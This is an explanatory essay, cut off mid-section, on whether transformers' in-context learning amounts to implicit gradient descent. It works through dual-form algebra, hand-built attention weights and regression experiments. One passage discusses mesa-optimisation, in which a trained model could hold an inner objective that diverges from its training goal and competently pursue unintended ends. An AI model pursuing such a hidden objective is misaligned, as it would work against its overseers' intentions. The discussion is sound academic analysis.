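# Does in-context learning perform implicit gradient descent? The claim and the evidence from similarity scores

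## What the claim says

In-context learning is the improvement a language model shows on a task when its prompt contains worked examples of that task. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, made the ability widely known. Without any gradient updates or fine-tuning, GPT-3 did better on many benchmarks when its prompt included examples. Why this works is still unsettled. In late 2022, several groups proposed that the model in effect trains on the examples while computing its answer, using gradient descent, the same procedure that set its weights.

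### Two ways to use the same examples

Suppose that someone wants a language model to judge film reviews. The prompt might be this string of text:

> Review: A warm, funny and beautifully acted film. Sentiment: Positive. Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative. Review: The script is lazy and the jokes fall flat. Sentiment:

The two labelled reviews are the demonstrations, and the unlabelled one is the query. The format follows a template that Dai, Sun and colleagues used for a collection of film reviews in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so they took whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" was more probable as the answer. Given only the query (the zero-shot setting), a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters labelled 65.9 per cent of the reviews correctly. With a set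 of up to 32 demonstrations, picked because it worked well, the same model reached 89.0 per cent.

Fine-tuning puts the same labelled reviews to a different use. The model receives a demonstration, and a loss function measures how wrong its output is: the loss is high if the model gave the correct label a low probability. Gradient descent then changes the weights a little so as to reduce the loss:

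$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The training software computes the gradient by backpropagation, working backwards from the output through all the layers of the model. The changed model then receives the query without the demonstrations. Dai and colleagues used each demonstration to update the weights once, in only one part of the model, which brought accuracy on the film reviews to 73.0 per cent.

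Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, wrote down what it would mean for the two procedures to be equivalent. Let $M_{\Theta_0}$ be the model with its pretrained weights, $S_1, \dots, S_N$ the demonstrations, $x$ the query, and $\Theta_S$ the weights after fine-tuning on those demonstrations. Then, for every choice of demonstrations and query from the task,

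$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1, S_2, \dots, S_N, x) = M_{\Theta_S}(x).$$

The left side of the equation has the old weights and a long prompt, and the right side has new weights and a short prompt. Shen and colleagues call this "algorithmic equivalence", although the equation compares only outputs, so two different algorithms could satisfy it.

### How the demonstrations reach the answer

The models in question are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module and a feed-forward network, and both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the sum after the last layer.

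Attention is the part that moves information from one token to another. From the vector $x$ of the current token, the module computes a query vector $q = W_Q x$ (not to be confused with the query in the prompt). From the vector $x_i$ of each token up to that point, it computes a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the weights that training has fixed. Leaving out a scaling factor, the result is

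$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot q)}.$$

The softmax function on the right turns the raw scores $k_i \cdot q$ into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The attention output is $a$. Some researchers instead compare the raw scores, which they call attention weights before softmax. A real layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each called a head.

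In the film-review prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, just after "Sentiment". The demonstrations can influence that prediction only through attention, by adding keys and values to the attention sum. Fine-tuning instead changes matrices such as $W_K$ and $W_V$, without adding terms to the sum. An algebraic identity called the dual form connects these seemingly different operations if the softmax is removed, which leaves linear attention. Dai and colleagues built their account on this identity.

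### Three claims under one slogan

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean that there are weights with which a transformer performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, that training on regression problems produces such weights, or that ordinary language models already have them.

The existence claim is about what the architecture can express. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues constructed the matrices for a single layer of linear attention by hand in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). With these matrices, the layer outputs the prediction a linear model would make after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This kind of proof requires no training, and it leaves open whether training would ever produce such matrices.

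The regression claim is about what small transformers learn when they are trained on regression problems. A typical set-up comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). The experimenter draws a random vector $w$ of 20 numbers and random inputs $x_i$, computes $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and gives the transformer the prompt $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}})$. The correct output is $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Since every prompt has a new $w$, the transformer cannot store the answer in its weights and has to work it out from the pairs. Here "in-context learning" means only this, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the model problem "deliberately removes language semantics". Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on similar prompts and checked whether the resulting weights matched the ones they had written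 by hand. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict sequences learns to implement one gradient step on a least-squares problem, if the sequences' starting points follow a suitable distribution.

The language-model claim is that models pretrained on ordinary text perform gradient descent when they receive demonstrations, even though nobody trained them to. This is the claim that would explain the film reviews. Dai and colleagues defend it under the name "implicit finetuning". They distinguish their work from the regression papers by noting that they analysed off-the-shelf GPT models instead of models trained from scratch for in-context learning, and used real language tasks instead of toy ones.

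The boundaries blur easily, partly because von Oswald and colleagues stated a hypothesis broader than their experiments. It covers transformers trained on "auto-regressive tasks" (predicting the next element of a sequence), which include language models. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" and described the findings as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems. Later summaries sometimes omit these limits. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, defines in-context learning as an ability of large language models, then adopts the view that transformers perform gradient-based optimisation in their forward pass (the computation from input to output), citing work on transformers trained on linear regression.

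Shen and colleagues sort the literature using two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is that for any transformer pretrained on unlabelled data, and for any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, either on the whole model or on some smaller model inside it. The much weaker Hypothesis 2 is that, for a given task, there are some transformer weights, either hand-written or trained for that task, that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The existence claim and the regression claim both fall under Hypothesis 2, while Hypothesis 1 is the broadest form of the language-model claim.

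Hypothesis 1 is universal, so one pretrained model that departs from gradient descent on one task is enough to refute it. Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong and that a more reasonable version might restrict the kind of task or the number of demonstrations, but they could not say what the restrictions should be. Evidence against Hypothesis 1 does not rule out the narrower claim that some pretrained models do something like gradient descent on some tasks.

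### Whose gradient?

A gradient is always the gradient of some loss with respect to some parameters, and the papers differ on which parameters they mean. For von Oswald and colleagues they are the parameters of a small model that exists only implicitly, as numbers inside the transformer's computation. Take a linear model with one parameter, $\hat{y} = wx$, and a prompt with the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. The squared-error loss is

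$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Starting from $w = 0$, the gradient is $-5$, and a step with learning rate 0.2 gives $w = 1$. The next step gives $w = 1.5$, and further steps approach the true value of 2. For a query of $x = 3$, the prediction rises from 0 to 3, then to 4.5, and approaches 6. The transformer's own weights carry out this arithmetic and stay fixed throughout.

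With several input dimensions, one gradient descent step from $w = 0$ gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, an average of the inputs weighted by their labels. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* lists the same average, without the factor $\eta$, as a baseline estimator alongside least squares and nearest neighbours, but does not call it gradient descent. An attention layer computes weighted sums, so it can produce this average easily.

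Dai and colleagues mean the gradient with respect to the transformer's own parameters. In the film-review case, the implicit update would have to imitate what fine-tuning does to the key and value matrices of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. No short formula gives that gradient, because it depends on every layer between a given matrix and the output, including the softmaxes and feed-forward networks.

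Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, pointed out this double use of the term and judged the two uses "incompatible". They named the idea that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the model itself the strong correspondence. In the shallow correspondence, the forward pass instead runs gradient descent on a small implicit model, such as a linear regression. They surveyed several of the regression papers and found only the shallow kind, with linear models or kernel regression (a non-linear relative of linear regression) as the small model. They also mention a construction in which a transformer's forward pass carries out the backward pass of a smaller transformer. The inner model is then richer than a regression, but the gradient is still not the larger transformer's own, and they knew of no sign that real models do this.

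The word "implicit" is also ambiguous. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a transformer block with a context gives the same output as the block without that context but with altered feed-forward weights. They state that the second computation never runs; it would only have produced the same result. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training, so it cannot show whether a model has learnt to learn from its prompt.

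### Why the evidence does not transfer

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. Hand-written weight matrices show that the architecture can implement gradient descent, but it can also implement other algorithms, and training determines which one the model learns. Von Oswald and colleagues raised this objection to a more complicated construction that another group had developed in parallel with theirs, because it was unclear whether training would find weights that match it.

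Extending the claim from regression to language is a bigger step. A regression transformer trains on the same kind of prompt it is later tested on, a series of input-output pairs, whereas a language model trains to predict the next word of natural text. Shen and colleagues argue that this changes both the range of tasks and the models that training produces. The demonstrations may also serve a different purpose in language models. In the regression prompts, they are the only source of information about $w$. The GPT model in the film-review example answered correctly about two thirds of the time without demonstrations, so the demonstrations may mainly indicate which task to perform, and Shen and colleagues suggest something similar.

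If the changes that a prompt makes inside GPT turn out not to resemble those made by fine-tuning, that counts against the strong correspondence in language models. It doesn't affect the regression results or rule out the possibility that a language model runs gradient descent on some small model of its own.

### The link to mesa-optimisation

Von Oswald and colleagues also connected the question to AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. No programmer writes that inner objective. It may agree with the training objective on the training data but diverge from it elsewhere, in which case the model could competently pursue something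 that nobody intended. Von Oswald and colleagues present their regression transformers as mesa-optimisers, and a follow-up from the same group, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), extends the idea to sequence models. In the regression case, the inner objective is only the squared error on the pairs in the prompt, which is far from the objectives that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues, those that generalise to the real world. One may also doubt whether a single gradient step, computed as a weighted sum, amounts to a search. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without optimising anything. Matching the outputs of gradient descent would therefore not be enough to make a language model a mesa-optimiser.

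## Mathematical arguments about what attention can compute

The mathematics starts from a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. When gradient descent updates this layer, the change in its output has the same form as linear attention over the training examples. Dai and colleagues used this equivalence to interpret attention in GPT as gradient descent, while von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that make an attention layer compute an actual gradient step. Later work dropped the restriction to linear attention and proved exact results for whole language models, but with a much weaker notion of gradient descent.

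### The dual form

Suppose that gradient descent trains a linear layer on the inputs $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$, starting from the weight matrix $W_0$. For the input $x'_i$ the layer outputs $z_i = Wx'_i$, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_i'^{\top}.$$

A column vector times a row vector, called an outer product, is a matrix, here of the same shape as $W$. Let $e_i = -\gamma\,\partial L/\partial z_i$ be the error signal for example $i$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. It points in the direction in which the output should move to reduce the loss. Each example adds $e_i x_i'^{\top}$ to the weights, so for a new input $x$ the trained layer computes

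$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i'^{\top}\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x'_i \cdot x).$$

The right-hand side is the same product, regrouped around the dot product $x_i'^{\top}x$, which is a single number. The sum now has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and the new input as the query. This is the dual form, which Dai and colleagues credit to Aizerman and colleagues (1964) and Irie and colleagues (2022). In this form, a trained layer is the untrained layer plus linear attention over the training examples, each weighted by its dot product with the new input.

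The earlier regression on the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ illustrates the identity. At the starting weight of 0, the errors are 2 and 4. Multiplying them by the learning rate of 0.2 and dividing by the number of examples gives error signals of $0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \cdot 4 = 0.4$. For the query $x = 3$, the dot products are 3 and 6, so the attention sum is $0.2 \cdot 3 + 0.4 \cdot 6 = 3$, the same prediction as after the first step of gradient descent.

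The identity also holds for further steps, but the error signals must be recomputed at each step. At $w = 1$ the model's predictions are too low by 1 on the first pair and by 2 on the second, so the new error signals are 0.1 and 0.2. They add $0.1 \cdot 3 + 0.2 \cdot 6 = 1.5$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5.

### Running the identity backwards

Dai and colleagues begin with attention and look for the gradient descent in it. They remove the softmax and the scaling factor, and then split the attention sum into two parts, one for the tokens $x_j$ of the query text and one for the tokens $x'_i$ of the demonstrations. For a token with query vector $q$, the result is

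$$\Big(\underbrace{\sum_j W_Vx_j\,(W_Kx_j)^{\top}}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}} + \underbrace{\sum_i W_Vx'_i\,(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\Big)\,q.$$

The subscripts stand for zero-shot learning and in-context learning. Dai and colleagues treat $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ as the initial parameters and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ as an update to them. They call the vector $W_Vx'_i$ a "meta-gradient" because it takes the place of the error signal $e_i$ in the dual form. They describe GPT as a "meta-optimizer" that produces meta-gradients in its forward pass and applies them through attention.

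The algebra is correct, but it doesn't justify calling the update gradient descent. Gradient descent changes a linear layer by a sum of outer products, but every matrix can be written as such a sum, so this form isn't evidence of gradient descent. An update is a gradient step only if the $e_i$ are derivatives of a loss. Dai and colleagues name no loss whose derivative would be $W_Vx'_i$, and the expression contains no comparison between a prediction and a label.

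The missing error can change the prediction. If the regression model already had the correct weight of 2, both error signals would be zero and gradient descent would leave its prediction at 6. An attention layer that used the labels as values, with the same factor of 0.1, would still add 3 and change the correct answer to 9. Lower layers of a transformer might compute prediction errors and store them in the vectors $x'_i$, where $W_V$ could extract them. The meta-gradient would then contain an error, but one would have to find that error in the model, since the rewriting doesn't show that it exists.

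The "initial parameters" $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ also differ from those of fine-tuning, which starts from the same weights for every query. $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is built from the query text, so it is a different matrix for every film review. Above the first layer, it also differs from the matrix of the zero-shot run, because attention in the lower layers has already moved information from the demonstrations into the query tokens, changing the vectors $x_j$ and the query vector $q$. The split into a zero-shot result and a contribution from the demonstrations is therefore exact only in the first layer, even without the softmax.

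For the comparison with fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues write a fine-tuned head in the same notation. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the query-text tokens, and let $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ be the changes that fine-tuning makes to the key and value matrices. Multiplying out their expression gives

$$\Delta W_{\text{FT}} = \Delta W_V XX^{\top}W_K^{\top} + W_V XX^{\top}\Delta W_K^{\top} + \Delta W_V XX^{\top}\Delta W_K^{\top}.$$

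Every term contains the query text, and the demonstrations enter only through $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$, which backpropagation computed from a loss. $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ contains the demonstration tokens directly and does not contain the query text. Both are differences from $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, but the algebra does not imply that they are similar.

Putting the softmax back changes the picture further. Attention weights have to sum to one, so the demonstrations can gain weight only if the query text loses it. If $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations, the output is

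$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{query text}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{demonstrations}},$$

where each term on the right is the output of attending to that part of the prompt alone. A gradient update adds something to the old result, whereas here the demonstrations partly replace it. The share $\lambda$ also depends on $q$ through exponentials, so in general no single matrix reproduces the change for every query vector. Dai and colleagues present the linear version as an approximation for "qualitative analysis" and give no estimate of the error it introduces.

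The derivation does not depend on training. It holds even if $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are random, or if the text before the query is a shopping list instead of a set of labelled reviews. A model that cannot learn in context would therefore also perform "meta-optimisation", which is why scores from models with random weights matter so much in the empirical debate.

Dai and colleagues also list properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share. Both use the same examples in the same order, and both act on attention keys and values. But the researchers gave fine-tuning these properties themselves by training only the key and value matrices, with one pass through the demonstrations in prompt order. The only other property they list is that both perform gradient descent, which is the claim in question. Their argument therefore depends on their measurements on real tasks.

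### Weights that do compute a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing error by putting each input and its label into a single token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. Their Proposition 1 concerns a reference model $W_0x$ and the squared-error loss averaged over $N$ pairs. It states that one can choose the matrices of a single linear attention head so that its output equals the effect of one gradient step on this loss. In block form the matrices are

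$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

where $I$ is an identity matrix of the appropriate size and $P$ is the projection that a transformer applies to the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. The key and query matrices keep the input part of a token and delete the label, so the score between two tokens is the dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value matrix turns a token into $(0,\ W_0x_i - y_i)$, the reference model's prediction minus the label. Here the prediction error does appear, and the loss it comes from is explicit. Adding everything up, the layer leaves the input part of each token alone and changes the label part to

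$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j) = y_j - \Delta W x_j.$$

The matrix $\Delta W$ is the change that one step of gradient descent would make to $W_0$. The layer subtracts $\Delta Wx_j$, the resulting change in the model's prediction, from each label $y_j$, while the transformer's weights stay fixed. The loss is the same as if $W_0$ had been updated, because the error $(W_0 + \Delta W)x_j - y_j$ equals $W_0x_j - (y_j - \Delta Wx_j)$.

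In the running example, $W_0 = 0$ and $P$ multiplies by $0.2/2 = 0.1$. The demonstration tokens are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and the query token is $(3, 0)$, with a zero in the label position. The values have $-2$ and $-4$ in that position, and the demonstrations' scores with the query token are 3 and 6. The layer therefore adds $0.1 \times (-2 \cdot 3 - 4 \cdot 6) = -3$ to the query token's final entry. Von Oswald and colleagues multiply this entry by $-1$ to read out the prediction, which gives $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6) = 3$, the same prediction as one step of gradient descent.

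A second layer with the same matrices performs the second step, because it receives the reduced labels that the first layer left behind:

| Layers applied | Label entry of first pair | Label entry of second pair | Label entry of query token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

This works only if the layers compute keys and values from the demonstrations alone. In the first layer the query token's value is zero, so including it doesn't change the result, but in the second layer it would attend to its own entry of $-3$ and make the sum wrong. Von Oswald and colleagues exclude the query token in the proposition, but note that in practice one can include it if the initial weight matrix is close to zero.

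A single layer here can be accurately described as doing either gradient descent or kernel smoothing. Starting from zero, it outputs a sum of the labels weighted by $x_i \cdot x$, which serves as the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If a feed-forward network first transforms the inputs into features $m(x)$, the kernel becomes $m(x_i)\cdot m(x)$, and the layer takes a gradient step for a linear model on those features. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions coincide for one layer, but prefer gradient descent because stacked layers keep revising the labels. In the table, for example, the second layer adds 1.5 to the prediction instead of another 3.

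Real prompts don't pack an input and its label into one token. Von Oswald and colleagues answer part of this objection with another construction, in which an earlier attention layer uses position information to copy each label into the token of the input that precedes it. That layer may be linear or have a softmax. The construction still assumes that the input is one vector and that the label is a quantity from which the model can subtract a prediction. In the film-review prompt, the input is a sentence spread over many tokens and the label is the word "Positive", so a language model would first have to convert both into a form suited to regression.

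The gradient step also relies on linear attention. Softmax turns the scores of 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the weighted average of the two labels is 3.9. For a query of $x = 30$, the average is almost exactly 4, while the gradient step predicts 30. A fixed projection can rescale these averages but cannot make them grow in proportion to the query.

A second head can get around this when the scores are small, because $\exp(s)$ is then roughly $1 + s$. The unwanted 1 is the same for every token, so the second head can cancel it by subtraction. Von Oswald and colleagues observed roughly this cancellation in a trained layer with two softmax heads. That layer came much closer to gradient descent than a layer with one head, but it still had difficulty matching gradient descent's loss.

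### Are the hand-written weights plausible?

Shen and colleagues doubt that language models could contain such matrices, partly because the projection $P = \frac{\eta}{N}I$ depends on the number of demonstrations, $N$. A trained model's weights stay fixed when the prompt length changes, and the formula is undefined for $N = 0$.

If training has fixed $P$ at some finite value, $N = 0$ is harmless, because without demonstrations there is nothing for $P$ to multiply. Longer prompts are a problem. If $P$ stays at 0.1 and the prompt repeats the two pairs 25 times, the sum is 25 times as large, so the layer behaves like a model with a weight of 25 and predicts 75 for $x = 3$. This is still a gradient step on the average loss, but with a learning rate of 5 instead of 0.2. A fixed linear layer therefore takes steps of a reasonable size only for prompts near a certain length. The softmax may help,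 because its denominator is roughly the number of tokens when the scores are small, which supplies the missing division by $N$.

Shen and colleagues also compare how sparse the construction's weight matrices are with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. If inputs and labels each have 4,096 dimensions, the size of a token vector in LLaMA-7B, the construction requires more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in $W_K$ and $W_Q$ to be zero, and about 75 per cent of those in $W_V$. Exact zeros are unlikely in a trained network, so they count weights below a small threshold instead. LLaMA's matrices are still far less sparse than the construction requires.

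This comparison fails because the construction isn't unique. As von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ matter, and one can even rescale these if the two factors cancel. For any rotation matrix $R$,

$$(RW_K)^{\top}(RW_Q) = W_K^{\top}R^{\top}RW_Q = W_K^{\top}W_Q,$$

so $RW_K$ and $RW_Q$ do the same job as the original pair. In the running example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns

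$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0\\ 0.71 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column of zeros remains only because inputs and labels occupy separate coordinates of the token. If the residual stream stored them along directions not aligned with the coordinate axes, compensating changes to the matrices could remove those zeros too. Counting small entries therefore can't show whether a model uses the construction.

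In any coordinates, however, some head must still compare inputs while ignoring labels, and its values must contain the difference between a prediction and a label. One could look for this structure in the products of LLaMA's matrices, but the sparsity counts don't measure it.

Shen and colleagues also argue from the training history of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They tested versions saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps on four classification datasets, with eight demonstrations. In-context performance stayed nearly constant over this period, while the average weights in $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ changed steadily. They concluded that many different weight settings can produce in-context learning, so a proof for one hand-picked setting cannot establish how real models learn in context.

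The conclusion is right, but the drift is weak evidence against gradient descent. Infinitely many sets of weights implement the same gradient step, and a model can move among them without changing what it computes. An average over all layers also can't show how much the heads responsible for in-context learning changed. A better test would track the two products in those heads from one saved version to the next.

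Only one of the three complaints, about prompt length, holds against every equivalent form of the construction, and it applies more to linear attention than to softmax attention. Shen and colleagues argue more broadly that such a proof is little evidence of what training on text produces, and this argument doesn't depend on any of the complaints.

### Prompts rewritten as weight changes

More recent results need neither linear attention nor special weights. Dherin and colleagues consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the token $x$ alone, and $A(C, x)$ the output when the context $C$ comes before it. They look for a change $\Delta W$ that lets the network do without the context:

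$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C, x).$$

If this equation holds, everything after the first matrix multiplication receives the same numbers in both cases, so the output is the same too. Many matrices satisfy it. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2},$$

provided that $A(x)$ isn't zero. This is a single outer product, a matrix of rank one. The theorem's only assumption about attention is that it can process a token with or without a context, so a recurrent network could take its place.

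For example, let $W = (2, 1)$, and let the attention output be $A(x) = (1, 1)$ without context and $A(C, x) = (3, 0)$ with it. The original weights give 3 without the context and 6 with it. The formula gives $\Delta W = (1.5, 1.5)$, and the new weights $W + \Delta W = (3.5, 2.5)$ applied to $A(x)$ also give 6.

The same change can be useless for another token. Suppose this token's attention output is $(1, -1)$ without the context and $(2, 1)$ with it. The correct result with the context is 5, but the altered weights give 1, the same result as the original weights without the context. The update has no effect on vectors at right angles to the $A(x)$ it was computed for. Each new token needs its own update because both $A(x)$ and the effect of the context on it depend on the current token.

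Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights from the demonstrations and applies it to every query, and Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence requires the same. An exact match is much easier to achieve if the weights may depend on the query. For linear attention, Dherin and colleagues show that the dependence on the context is contained in the fixed matrix $\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}$, which is the $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ of Dai and colleagues. But converting this matrix into a change to $W$ still requires an additional factor that depends on the token.

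Dherin and colleagues also tried to find one update for all queries. Using a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they computed the exact updates for up to 100 queries and fitted a single matrix to them by least squares. Fitting to more queries made the matrix work better on new ones. The matrix is still an approximation, and they note that for general transformer blocks, no single fixed update can represent the context exactly.

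The original theorem used constant bias terms to handle the residual stream, so it did not cover the blocks of current language models, which typically lack them. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such blocks. In a block like those of Google's Gemma models, the context changes both the input to the feed-forward network and the vector that bypasses it. Rank-one changes to two weight matrices cancel the effect on the input. A change to a vector that rescales the network's output then adds what is missing from the bypass.

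Once the first block's output matches, the second block receives the right input, and the procedure repeats through the last block. Goldwaser and colleagues prove similar results for architectures such as Llama, Falcon and GPT-J. The equivalence can fail if a block normalises its final output to a fixed length and has no adjustable scale, because no weight change can make the output long enough.

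They tested the method on Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. One copy of the model received the prompt. The other received only the current token and freshly computed weights, without the prompt or the words generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, both copies chose the same word at every step. With less precise 16-bit numbers, they agreed on 87.5 per cent of the words, and a numerically more stable version of the update restored full agreement. These tests confirm the algebra on real models, but they don't test for learning from demonstrations because the prompt contained none.

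Computing the new weights also requires first running the model with the full prompt and recording what each layer produces. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many updates would give the same output. They chose theirs because rank-one changes are minimal and easier to interpret, and because spreading the changes over the layers keeps each one small. In principle, changing only the last layer would be enough, but this led to numerical problems in their experiments. The exact updates are therefore one possible description of the prompt's effect, which the researchers chose rather than found inside the model.

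Both groups nevertheless connect their updates to gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues add the context tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ one at a time and compute the equivalent weights $W_1, W_2, \dots$ for the same final token $x$. They then write each change as a gradient step:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla_W L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top}W), \qquad h = \frac{1}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

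The trace here is the sum of all entries of $W$, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of $\Delta_i$. It is a linear function of $W$, so its gradient is simply $\Delta_i$. That matrix is

$$\Delta_i = W_0\big(A(c_1,\dots,c_i,x) - A(c_1,\dots,c_{i+1},x)\big)A(x)^{\top},$$

which measures how much the next context token changes the attention output.

One can describe any sequence of numbers in this way. Suppose a weight moves arbitrarily from 0 to 7 and then to $-2$. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-7w$, and the second is a gradient step on the loss $9w$. Each loss is derived from the move it is supposed to explain, and neither has a minimum. Dherin and colleagues note in a remark on their proposition that any sequence of additive updates has such a form, so the proposition is informative because of the structure of $\Delta_i$, not because the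 updates can be written as gradient descent.

Goldwaser and colleagues derive the same kind of loss for modern blocks and argue that the weight changes are more than "algebraic rearrangements". Yet their losses for the intermediate steps contain activations computed from the full context, so no one could write those losses down from the first few tokens alone. Ordinary gradient descent needs only the data it has processed so far. In their conclusion, they describe language models as architectures that "implicitly fine-tune themselves", but they are more careful in their limitations section, where they say that the equivalence does not show that a transformer executes this learning algorithm.

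None of this requires trained weights. To recover gradient descent on an ordinary loss, Dherin and colleagues must return to linear attention and choose the weights. They set the values equal to the tokens $(x_i, y_i)$, restrict the keys and queries to the inputs, and set the feed-forward matrix to $(\omega_0, -1)$. This matrix turns each value into $\omega_0x_i - y_i$, the prediction error of a linear model with weight $\omega_0$. The implicit update then equals one gradient step on the summed squared error. Von Oswald and colleagues used the same trick, but did the subtraction in the attention layer instead of the feed-forward network.

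For softmax attention, Dherin and colleagues offer an experiment instead of a proof. They took a transformer trained on linear regression, fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the examples in a prompt, and compared the result with the implicit updates for the same examples. Both reduced the error on the query similarly, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. The training matters here because the algebra guarantees an equivalent update for any weights, but not that the update reduces the error.

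## Experiments on small transformers trained for regression

A layer of linear attention with hand-written weights can perform a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems to find out whether training produces such weights. Trained single-layer models match the hand-written construction almost exactly. Deeper models match plain gradient descent less closely, and other groups have matched them to different algorithms.

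### One trained layer

The prompts had the regression format described earlier, with ten input-label pairs and a query. The task weights $w$ came from a normal distribution, the inputs had ten entries between −1 and 1, and the labels contained no noise. Each token held an input and its label, as in the construction. Training minimised the layer's squared error on the query alone, using 2,048 new tasks at every step.

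The comparison model was a layer with the constructed weights, which takes one step of gradient descent from $w = 0$. Its only free parameter was the learning rate, which von Oswald and colleagues chose to minimize the loss on 10,000 tasks. They therefore fitted it to the regression problem, not to the trained layer's predictions.

On 10,000 validation tasks, they measured the distance between the two layers' predictions and the cosine similarity between their sensitivities, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query input. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 if they point in the same direction. Both layers predict $\hat{y} = \hat{w} \cdot x$ for some vector $\hat{w}$ that depends on the demonstrations, so the sensitivity is $\hat{w}$ itself, and comparing sensitivities compares the whole linear model that each layer has inferred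 from the prompt. The cosine similarity was close to 1, the distances were small, and the two layers had the same loss.

Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that two different algorithms could still produce such numbers, and they ran three further tests.

### Tests that go beyond similar predictions

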